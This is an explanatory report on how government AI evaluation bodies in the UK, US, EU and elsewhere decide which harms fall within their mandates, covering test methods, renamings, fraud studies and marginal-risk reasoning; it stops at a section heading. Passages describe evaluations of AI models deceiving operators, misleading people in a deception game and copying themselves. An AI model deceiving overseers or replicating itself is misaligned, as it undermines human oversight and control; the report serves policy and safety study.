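# How government AI evaluation bodies should decide which harms fall within their mandate

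## What does a government AI evaluation body do, and what does its mandate settle?

Government AI evaluation bodies are public organisations that test AI systems and report on their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. They mainly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of the Cabinet Office and exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Both were originally called an "AI Safety Institute".

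Each body works under a mandate, the set of harms, systems and tasks that its government has officially given it. "Scope" refers to the harms alone. Somebody has to set the scope because a thorough test takes weeks of specialists' time, and a team that spends a month on biological weapons can't use that month to test hiring software for bias.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treated the British, American and Japanese bodies as one type. All three were technical government institutions with a remit for the safety of advanced AI, no regulatory powers and no responsibility for AI policy at large. They did research, worked on standards and brought governments, companies and academics together, and evaluations were part of all this work. In practice they were less alike. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers,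 while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would draw on other countries' tests.

### How one evaluation runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) described its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024. It called parts of the method a work in progress, and details will have changed since, but the account shows what an evaluation body does.

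Testers first need access to the model. The public version refuses many harmful requests, so testing it alone measures the refusals as much as the model's abilities. AISI therefore asked developers for a "helpful-only" version, without the training to refuse, alongside the version meant for release. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task), see the company's own test results, and have a guarantee that the company would not log the tests. Companies grant all this voluntarily. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Such access also creates risks, such as leaks of trade secrets or attack methods. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, sets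 out which risks go with which kind of access.

The team then chooses which harms to test for. AISI's rule of thumb was to take the critical risks with the greatest potential for damage, and to prefer areas where government has special knowledge and nobody else is doing the work. For each harm, the team builds a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to real-world damage, including who the attacker is, what stands in the way, and where an AI system could help. The team bases the test on this model, so if the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as though an inexperienced person wrote them. Where a direct test would itself be dangerous, the team uses a harmless stand-in task and has to show that it is a fair substitute.

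AISI listed several kinds of test. The least resource-intensive is an automated set of questions, with answers that another AI model marks against a rubric written by human experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer. In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. Human uplift studies compare people who have the AI system with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. AISI planned to run these tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result triggers a second round with more human effort, and the most intensive round can take several weeks.

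A score means little without something to compare it with. AISI compares models with human experts, with novices or with earlier models, depending on the harm. The comparison gives an estimate of marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a world with only older models. The choice of baseline can change the answer a good deal: a model may add much to what a novice finds through a search engine and almost nothing to what last year's models already offered. Practice here is still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) went out as a draft on 24 November, with comments open until February 2027. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term CAISSI now uses where most others write "AI".)

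Release dates put testers under time pressure, so AISI writes and approves the test design, and even a draft of the results section, before it receives the model. It then gives its findings to government and to the developer, ideally early enough for the developer to repair weak safeguards before release. According to techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, AISI publishes only selected results and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests.

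### Why most of these bodies do not regulate

Evaluating an AI system means finding out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold, while regulating it means deciding whether a company may release it, on what conditions and with what penalty for a breach. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the new institute (AISI) is "not a regulator", will not designate any system as safe and will not be responsible for release decisions. AISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but it has no power of its own to stop the release.

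One reason for the separation is that the science of evaluation is still immature. In 2024 AISI thought the science was too young to certify a system as safe, and in early 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Raconteur, a British business publication, reports in *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to AISI but objected that British and American tests differ. A regulator that blocked a product based on such a test would have trouble defending the decision.

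Araujo and colleagues add institutional reasons for not giving these bodies regulatory powers. Such powers bring procedure and political conflict, and the first institutes benefited from being small, expert and quick. The institutes also needed companies to share unreleased models, which is easier to request without the power to fine them. Of all these reasons, the immaturity of the science seems the most likely to stop applying.

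One drawback of this arrangement is that a body without powers can only ask for access. Araujo and colleagues mention press reports, which AISI denied, that companies had failed to give it the access it wanted. Dependence on goodwill also raises concerns about capture, in which a public body is steered away from the public interest by the companies it oversees (industry capture) or by the government of the day (political capture). Araujo and colleagues recommend openness and would leave enforcement to other agencies, but they concede that a single agency with both the expertise and the powers might write technically sounder rules. The EU's AI Office is roughly such an agency, since it evaluates general-purpose models and also regulates under the EU's AI Act.

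### The four choices in a mandate

A mandate's writers must choose which harms and systems the evaluation body covers, what tasks it performs and what powers it has. CAISSI's short official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, shows all four choices.

CAISI evaluates American and foreign commercial AI systems for capabilities that may threaten national security, with particular attention to systems from adversary countries. It focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Besides testing, it drafts guidelines, helps industry develop voluntary standards, compares American with foreign systems, and represents US interests abroad against regulation it considers burdensome. NIST's list of its recent work also includes an agreement to support AI evaluation in federal procurement. Its powers are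 limited because it relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

An evaluation body's work can expand into areas that have little to do with harm. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity among its 2026 activities, alongside cyber tests of new models, free software for other testers and grants for outside research.

An evaluation body can miss a harm that its mandate covers if the harm comes mostly from models it doesn't select for testing. In 2024, AISI selected models that it expected to match or beat the best existing ones, based partly on the amount of computing power used to train them, and admitted that this could miss other systems that pose a risk.

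### What follows from putting fraud in scope

AI-assisted fraud shows how the choice of harms affects an evaluation body's work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) includes it in its scope, and this first affected recruitment. In mid-2025 AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* advertised for a head of criminal-misuse work, a research scientist and a research engineer, and described collaboration with the government's experts on serious crime. *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), from the British technology news site UKTN, linked the posts to a new national-security remit that no longer included bias or freedom of speech.

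The tests followed in February 2026. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios, which cover romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. Each had three kinds of offender, from a person without technical skill to an organised group. The work required detectives' knowledge, whereas a biological test requires a virologist's, and serving law-enforcement experts helped write the scoring rules. One score measured whether a criminal could use the model's answer directly, and the other measured whether the model gathered information better than a basic web search, the baseline for marginal risk. AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models.

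Fraud also changes whose cooperation a body needs. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports that the most useful answers came almost entirely from open-weight models, which anyone can download, after their safeguards had been weakened or removed. An agreement with a leading laboratory gives a body no control over those models. AISI's 2025 plans extended to consumer apps that edit or generate content, and in February 2026 it announced a partnership on voice AI with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic speech. AISI would have had much less reason to approach ElevenLabs if it had looked only for weapons risks.

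Finally, a body's scope affects what the public learns about AI harms. AISI could report that text-based models currently give fraudsters limited practical help: 88.5% of answers scored low for direct usefulness and 67.5% scored low for information, while only 5 to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight. The study covered only text, though, and realistic fake audio and video came first among the capabilities that had worried AISI the year before. It still gave the public a measurement of a crime that ordinary people encounter, and CAISSI's stated focus gives it little reason to publish one on romance scams. When a body does not look for a harm because its mandate, or its reading of the mandate, leaves that harm out, the public cannot infer from the body's silence how large the harm is.

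### Two ways to draw the scope

A capability-linked mandate covers a harm only if it arises from what advanced AI systems are newly able to do. Help with making a pathogen would usually qualify, while discrimination by a hiring tool usually would not. The main alternative is a mandate for any serious harm from AI. The UK government's 2023 paper came close to this, defining AI safety to include deliberate and accidental harms to individuals and nations, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It also listed bias and privacy among the subjects of early tests. Fraud is harder to classify under a capability-linked mandate. AISI found that the help a model gave with fraud depended on its safety training, and saw no similar trend with larger or newer models, so whether the mandate covers fraud would depend on its wording.

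The main argument for the capability-linked mandate is division of labour. Discrimination and unsafe products already have their own laws and agencies, and Araujo and colleagues argue that such agencies will deal better with AI's effects in their sectors than one new body could. The newest models are different because their abilities change fast, governments have a lot to catch up on, and some of the tests need secret knowledge that only a state has. A small team that keeps to this work can recruit specialists and build in-depth tests. Each harm added to its mandate takes testers away from dangers that few others are equipped to measure. The team can also publicly cite marginal risk as its reason for turning a subject down.

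Supporters of the wider mandate can answer that a harm matters to its victim whether or not the capability behind it is new. The UK government wrote in 2023 that some AI risks were already harming people, that advances at the frontier made them worse, and that existing harms would probably grow as AI spread through society. An evaluation body may also be the only part of government with both skilled testers and access to unreleased models, so a sectoral agency made responsible for bias or manipulation may be unable to measure it. Araujo and colleagues cite critics from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, who argue that the usual tests cover bias and fairness poorly and miss what happens when people use a model in real settings. The UK government also gave its institute the mission of minimising surprise, but a list of dangerous capabilities can include only dangers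 that somebody has already thought of.

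## Which harms do the existing bodies cover?

The UK, the US and the EU have each put their choice of harms in writing. British ministers published a broad list in 2023 and removed bias from it in 2025. The US Commerce Department has tied its centre's tests to national security since June 2025. The EU defined the relevant risks in a law, and independent experts then drafted a code that specifies which of them a developer must always assess. The texts are short, and small differences in wording considerably affect which harms they cover.

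### The UK's list of 2023

The UK government's founding paper for AISI named four areas for early evaluations. "Dual-use capabilities" meant abilities that a malicious user could use to cause harm, such as help with cybercrime, chemical or biological science, disinformation campaigns and acquiring weapons. "Societal impacts" included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy. "System safety and security" covered testers' attempts to break a model's safeguards. "Loss of control" covered tests of whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

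The government limited the institute to the most advanced AI, but not to new kinds of harm. It expected societal harms to need other methods. Some of that work would take place after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports, and would build on research at bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. A laboratory test before release can show that a model gives biased answers, but not how often people lose or are denied jobs because of them. The government also wrote that the four areas would probably expand as the institute grew.

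### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the change in two texts that are not quite consistent.

In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He had set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and had told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed. He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves, through loss of control, as well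 as from people misusing them.

The other text, Kyle's statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), used softer words. Kyle said that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, and that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The letter reads as a decision about future work, while the statement presents the new name as a better label for the same work.

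The founding paper counts against the claim of continuity, since its list included both biased outputs and systemic discrimination, but AISI's early output gives the claim some support. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* describes its first technical post, from May 2024, as covering cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, plus the strength of safeguards. Kyle's exclusion of freedom of speech is odder still, because the government had never listed it, including among the four areas of 2023. This suggests that part of the purpose was to tell the public what sort of body AISI was.

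Kyle argued that his department already dealt with bias elsewhere, not that bias was unimportant. He pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and to the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that an AI system is fit to use. Critics such as AI Now, an American research organisation, saw a turn towards defence and national security. No Act of Parliament had set the institute's scope, so a minister could change it with a letter and a statement.

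### What the institute says it studies now

Three months later AISI published a fuller account of its priorities, and it is much less narrow than the letter. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives three considerations for choosing subjects. AISI looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, for risks that the most advanced AI capabilities make particularly worse, and for solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver. It then names six areas:

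- cyber misuse, which covers attacks on or through computer systems;
- dual-use science, on which AISI gives no details for security reasons;
- criminal misuse;
- autonomous systems, including loss of human control;
- societal resilience, meaning risks that emerge as people and institutions use frontier AI widely;
- human influence, meaning the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people.

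Much of the 2023 "societal impacts" heading remains here under other names. Manipulation has its own area, and psychological harm is covered by studies of the one-sided emotional bonds people form with chatbots. Bias and systemic discrimination are gone, and privacy has no area of its own. AISI has added subjects that the four areas of 2023 did not mention, such as labour market disruption, over-reliance on AI, and instability when many AI agents interact in the same market. It called societal resilience a new activity for 2025, so this work began in the same year that ministers recast the institute as a security body.

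The second consideration, on harms that advanced capabilities make worse, is close to a capability-linked mandate. But the AI Security Institute (AISI) treats it as one factor among several, and some of its work would be hard to justify if this factor were a strict requirement. When AISI explained why it set up a Societal Resilience Team, it cited chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm and schools where AI tools were undermining learning. Those harms came from widely available products, and they depend at least as much on how many people use a chatbot as on what the newest model can do.

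AISI's publications since the renaming confirm that it does the wider work. In September 2025 it published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. Its large experiments on how AI persuades people appeared in the journal *Science* that December. In April 2026 it reported that the phrasing of a question affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells users what they want to hear. In June it released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The test draws on the ways real users ask, and it covers five languages in both text and speech. In an earlier AISI survey of more than a thousand people, most British respondents agreed that AI should disclose that it is not human.

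The institute can connect this work to security when it needs to. One experiment in the research agenda is a game in which a detective questions a player through a chat window and tries to work out the player's gender. The player is told to be honest or to deceive, and an AI system can act as either the detective or the player. The game measures how well the system reads and misleads people, which AISI describes as a critical link in the chain that leads to loss of control. AISI also wants to use its knowledge of persuasion to study how attackers deceive staff during cyber-attacks. A harm is therefore easier to keep in scope if it could plausibly lead to a security threat, and hiring discrimination has no obvious way of doing so.

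Still, influence and social effects are a small part of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) output. Between January and October 2026, AISI filed two blog posts under "Human Influence" and six under "Red Team", and published about eight more on cyber-attack and defence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers early signs of wider social effects, such as growing political use of AI and greater powers of persuasion, alongside measurements that matter more directly to security. For example, the success rate on tests of whether a model can copy itself rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had seen no model try this spontaneously.

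### The move to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Responsibility for online safety, misinformation and disinformation moved to the department for culture and media. The fact sheet contains no new list of harms for AISI, so the 2025 texts remain the best guide to its scope.

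The move weakens one of the reasons for that scope. Kyle could leave bias out of AISI's work because colleagues in the same department were handling it, and that department no longer exists. The fact sheet does not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or the assurance work, so it is unclear from it who is responsible for them now. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop wrote for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that the old department's advantage was its ability to consider AI as a whole. The minister for AI now has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which runs the government's digital service.

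### The US: from safety to "demonstrable risks"

The American body has had three names in three years. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. Its first tasks included developing standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments where researchers could examine both emerging risks and known impacts. Like the British paper of the same month, these tasks allowed for work on harms that people were already suffering. In late 2024, the institute and AISI jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

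In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but national security still became the main test of what the centre would examine. The Commerce Department's announcement, reproduced by the American science-policy organisation SSTI, gave CAISI six tasks. One was to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

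That sentence limits the scope twice. A harm must first bear on national security, which excludes discrimination. Bias in hiring software is easy to demonstrate, but it isn't normally a threat to the nation. The centre then concentrates on the harms it can demonstrate. The announcement does not define what counts as demonstrating a harm. It could mean that a test has already shown the dangerous ability in an existing model, or only that a test could in principle show it. Under the stricter reading, CAISI would not work on loss of control until a model had escaped control. Under the looser one, it could build tests in advance. "Such as" leaves the list of harms open, so the text permits either reading.

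Two more of the tasks concern rival countries' systems. The centre evaluates:

- the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI;
- security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence that could come from using adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert, malicious behaviour.

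The task on vulnerabilities describes a harm, because an agency or company that installs a foreign model could import a hidden weakness with it. Much of the task on capabilities is gathering intelligence about competitors. Knowing who is ahead may be useful to the government, but the work takes testers' time without identifying anyone who might get hurt. CAISI has carried out both tasks on Chinese models. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and worked with AISI on the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, which they found trails the leading closed American models.

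FedScoop, a news site that covers technology in the US government, judged at the time that the centre's main role was "more or less the same" as before. The centre's method had changed little, since it still tested models with companies' consent, but its list of harms and its attention to rivals had become much more specific.

The change also affected the agreements that give the centre its access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the president's AI action plan. Companies that sign these agreements accept tests within the current mandate, so a later government might have to renegotiate to examine other harms.

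According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI then became CAISSI, its third name, but its written scope did not widen. The task list that NIST now publishes is almost word for word the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The same three examples follow "demonstrable risks", and the tasks on adversaries are unchanged.

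### Cyber tests outside CAISSI

The more important American change of 2026 gave part of the work to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST, the parent of CAISI, is only one of the bodies the three agencies must consult.

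Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any licence or advance approval for new models. Its scope is narrower than CAISSI's because a model qualifies on its cyber capabilities alone. A model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, although CAISSI could still test it under its own mandate.

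Outsiders now find it harder to see how much of its mandate CAISSI uses. In June 2026 Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. The government finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Publication had not ended altogether, since NIST issued draft guidance on measuring uplift later that month.

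Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the centre's responsibilities are not set out in law. Bills on the subject are before Congress, but for now a commerce secretary can change those responsibilities, much as Kyle changed the British body's.

### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's choice is harder to change because it is written into the AI Act. The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably damage public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it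 must be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that build on the models.

This is a capability-linked mandate written into law. Suppose a model that sorts job applications scores women lower. The harm affects a fundamental right, and it could spread to thousands of employers. But much older and simpler software can discriminate in the same way, so it is hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. Expert-level help with designing a pathogen meets that condition more easily, provided that only the best models can give it.

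Under that proviso, once ordinary models can give the same help, a literal reader could argue that the risk is no longer specific to frontier models, even though the danger to the public has grown. The EU's code avoids this problem for the gravest risks by naming them.

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). It uses this threshold to select models and relies on its definition of systemic risk to determine which harms are covered. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and they asked the European Commission to make clear that the duties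 apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

### Four fixed risks and a process for finding others

The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies may follow it voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and the AI Office uses it to assess those that do. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every company that signs must address four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Three of these overlap with CAISI's examples or with AISI's security work. Only harmful manipulation clearly goes beyond CAISI's list, and it corresponds to what AISI calls human influence.

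The Code also contains a catch-all clause, a provision that brings unlisted harms into scope if they meet a general description. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the steps:

1. The company compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and be systemic. It starts from the types of risk in an appendix, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being.
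2. It analyses the nature and the sources of each risk on the list.
3. On that basis it decides which of them are systemic risks stemming from this model.

In compiling the list, the company must take account of serious incidents and near misses, what it learns by monitoring its models after release, and general evidence, for which the Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases and forecasts. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel, and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for the purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. A finding by an evaluation body in one country could therefore lead a company to add a harm to its list in Europe.

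A company treats any other risk it identifies in the same way as the four fixed ones. It writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, evaluates the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. The company has to do all this before it puts the model on the market.

In the third step, a company can't remove a fixed risk such as cyber offence from its assessment by arguing that the risk is not systemic. It can argue this about other risks, such as discrimination, for which the definition in the Act gives it a good argument.

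### The dispute over discrimination

Early drafts of the Code required every company to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters moved it to a list of further risks for potential consideration, alongside other threats to fundamental rights. Civil-society organisations objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act. They argued that the drafters were making optional something that the legislators had meant to be binding.

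Each side could find support in Article 3(65). Critics could point out that the article lists fundamental rights alongside public health and safety, without ranking rights lower. A company that can choose whether to look for discrimination also has an obvious reason not to. Defenders of the shorter list could answer that the definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and most discrimination by AI is not. They could add that the Code operates alongside EU equality and data-protection law, which applies to discrimination whether or not the software is advanced.

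Both readings are reasonable, and they differ over what "specific" requires. If the harm must be one that only the most advanced models can cause, discrimination is nearly always excluded. If advanced capabilities need only make the harm considerably worse, some discrimination is included, for instance when a capable agent makes decisions that employers would never have left to older software. AISI's research agenda uses the looser kind of test, referring to risks that advanced capabilities particularly exacerbate.

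The final Code is a compromise. It does not restore discrimination to the four compulsory risks, but it commits signatories to a process for identifying other risks, starting from a list of types that includes risks to fundamental rights. A company may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but it must consider the question. The effect of this requirement depends on how closely the AI Office examines the reasons for such conclusions. If companies can dismiss the risk briefly and nobody challenges them, the requirement will have much the same effect as the third draft's optional list.

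### Nine bodies compared

Several other governments have given their institutes a wider scope than the UK and the US now do. Japan's institute published an evaluation guide in 2024 that covers fairness, privacy, misinformation and security. India's institute, announced in January 2025, belongs to a national programme that funds research on bias and on detecting deepfakes. South Korea's institute began work in November 2024 inside a public research institute, and it now has a legal basis in a general AI law that took effect in January 2026. The law refers broadly to protecting people's lives, bodies and property and to maintaining trust in AI.

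Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre in May 2024, and Canada set up its institute that November with a research programme on advanced AI. Australia announced an institute a year later to monitor and test new systems and advise ministers and existing regulators. In May 2026 it agreed with the AI Security Institute to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings.

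Among the nine, only the EU's AI Office can penalise a company for what it finds. The other eight research, test and advise, so a wide scope places little burden on companies and mostly takes up the bodies' own time. A harm on the EU's compulsory list creates work for every company that signs the Code, which helps explain why people fought so hard over that list. The entries below for the six bodies outside the UK, the US and the EU are based on their founding terms or, for South Korea, the later law. These bodies' day-to-day priorities may have changed since.

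| Body | Harms covered | Legal basis | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Cyber and weapons misuse, crime, loss of control, human influence, societal resilience; no focus on bias or freedom of speech | Ministerial decisions | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| US: CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | "Demonstrable risks" to national security; vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Commerce Department decisions; duties not codified | None; voluntary agreements |
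| EU: AI Office | Systemic risks: four fixed, others through a set process | AI Act | Can evaluate models; the Commission can restrict them and fine companies |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security | Government decision; hosted by a public IT agency | None; guidance |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Risks to life, body and property; trust in AI | AI Basic Act | None of its own; a ministry enforces the Act |
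| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Safety of AI models; reliability of AI-generated content | Government designation of a university centre | None; research and testing |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Risks of advanced AI, including misuse of synthetic content | Government programme | None; research |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms | Government decision; part of the industry department | None; testing and advice |
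| India: AI Safety Institute | Bias, deepfakes, privacy, security | Part of the national IndiaAI programme | None; research and guidance |

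## What tests could decide whether a harm is in scope?

The written mandates of the British, American and European bodies each mix several rules for choosing harms. The rules are easier to judge one at a time, because each has its own rationale and deals badly with its own kind of harm. Five tests account for most of what governments have used or proposed:

- marginal risk, which covers a harm if advanced AI capabilities add enough to it;
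- a severity threshold, which covers a harm if one event could kill enough people or destroy enough property;
- a list of subjects, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons;
- comparative advantage, which covers a harm if only a government has the secret knowledge or the access to models that a test requires;
- serious harm, which covers anything AI does that badly damages people or their rights.

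### Marginal risk from advanced capability

Under this test, a body takes up a harm only if the abilities of advanced AI make it worse than it would be under a stated baseline. This is the basis of a capability-linked mandate, and it entered AI policy through an argument about open-weight models. Some researchers feared that freely downloadable models would help people make bioweapons or run scams. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that what matters is how much risk such a model adds to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. A model that recites facts about a dangerous pathogen adds little if the same facts are on Wikipedia. An earlier policy brief had recommended thinking in these terms, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records, and Kapoor and colleagues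 turned the recommendation into a procedure:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The six were not necessarily wrong, but none was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk. Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software weaknesses, since attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgement applied to the models of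 early 2024. Two years later, the US government considered the cyber capabilities of new models serious enough to need their own classified measurement process.

In the other case, fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people without any skill make them of a particular person. This case shows that the test has two parts. AI has to add to the harm, and the addition has to come from advanced capability. The image generators met only the first condition. Many could run on a phone, so they were far from the frontier, and a strict capability-linked mandate would exclude them even though the added harm was large and well documented.

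The main reason to use marginal risk is that it directs testers to the harms that new models are changing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it over total risk for most harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, as opposed to harms that AI creates, such as a system going rogue. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason too. Nobody has good data on the total risk of a catastrophe that is rare or has never happened, but testers can often tell whether a model makes one easier. A principle in European transport regulation already takes this approach, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

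### How the baseline decides the scope

The test can be written as a formula:

Marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm under the baseline

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk as expected harm, which is the sum, over a fixed period, of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing £1 billion is an expected harm of £10 million a year.

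The figures below are invented. They give yearly losses in millions of pounds, with deaths and injuries converted to money.

| Harm | With the new model | With older models only | With no AI | Margin over no AI | Margin over older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | 60 | 15 | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| Fraud | 1,050 | 1,045 | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Chatbot-encouraged self-harm | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

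Suppose an evaluation body takes up any harm with a margin of at least 30. All three harms are in scope when the baseline is a world without AI, but only weapons misuse is in scope when the baseline is a world with older models. The model and its victims are the same in both columns, so the choice of baseline effectively determines which harms are in scope.

The fraud row also shows why the margin should be an amount and not a percentage. Compared with no AI, fraud has risen by 5% and weapons misuse by 500%, yet each increase costs £50 million. A body that ranked harms by percentage growth would neglect common harms such as fraud. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

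The zero for self-harm depends on the assumption that people are only switching from their old chatbot to the new one. Williams and colleagues expect harms of this kind to grow with the number of users. If the new model attracted people who had never used a chatbot, losses would rise even though conversations were no worse than before. Comparing the two models' answers in a laboratory would not detect this increase.

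### The dispute over older models as a baseline

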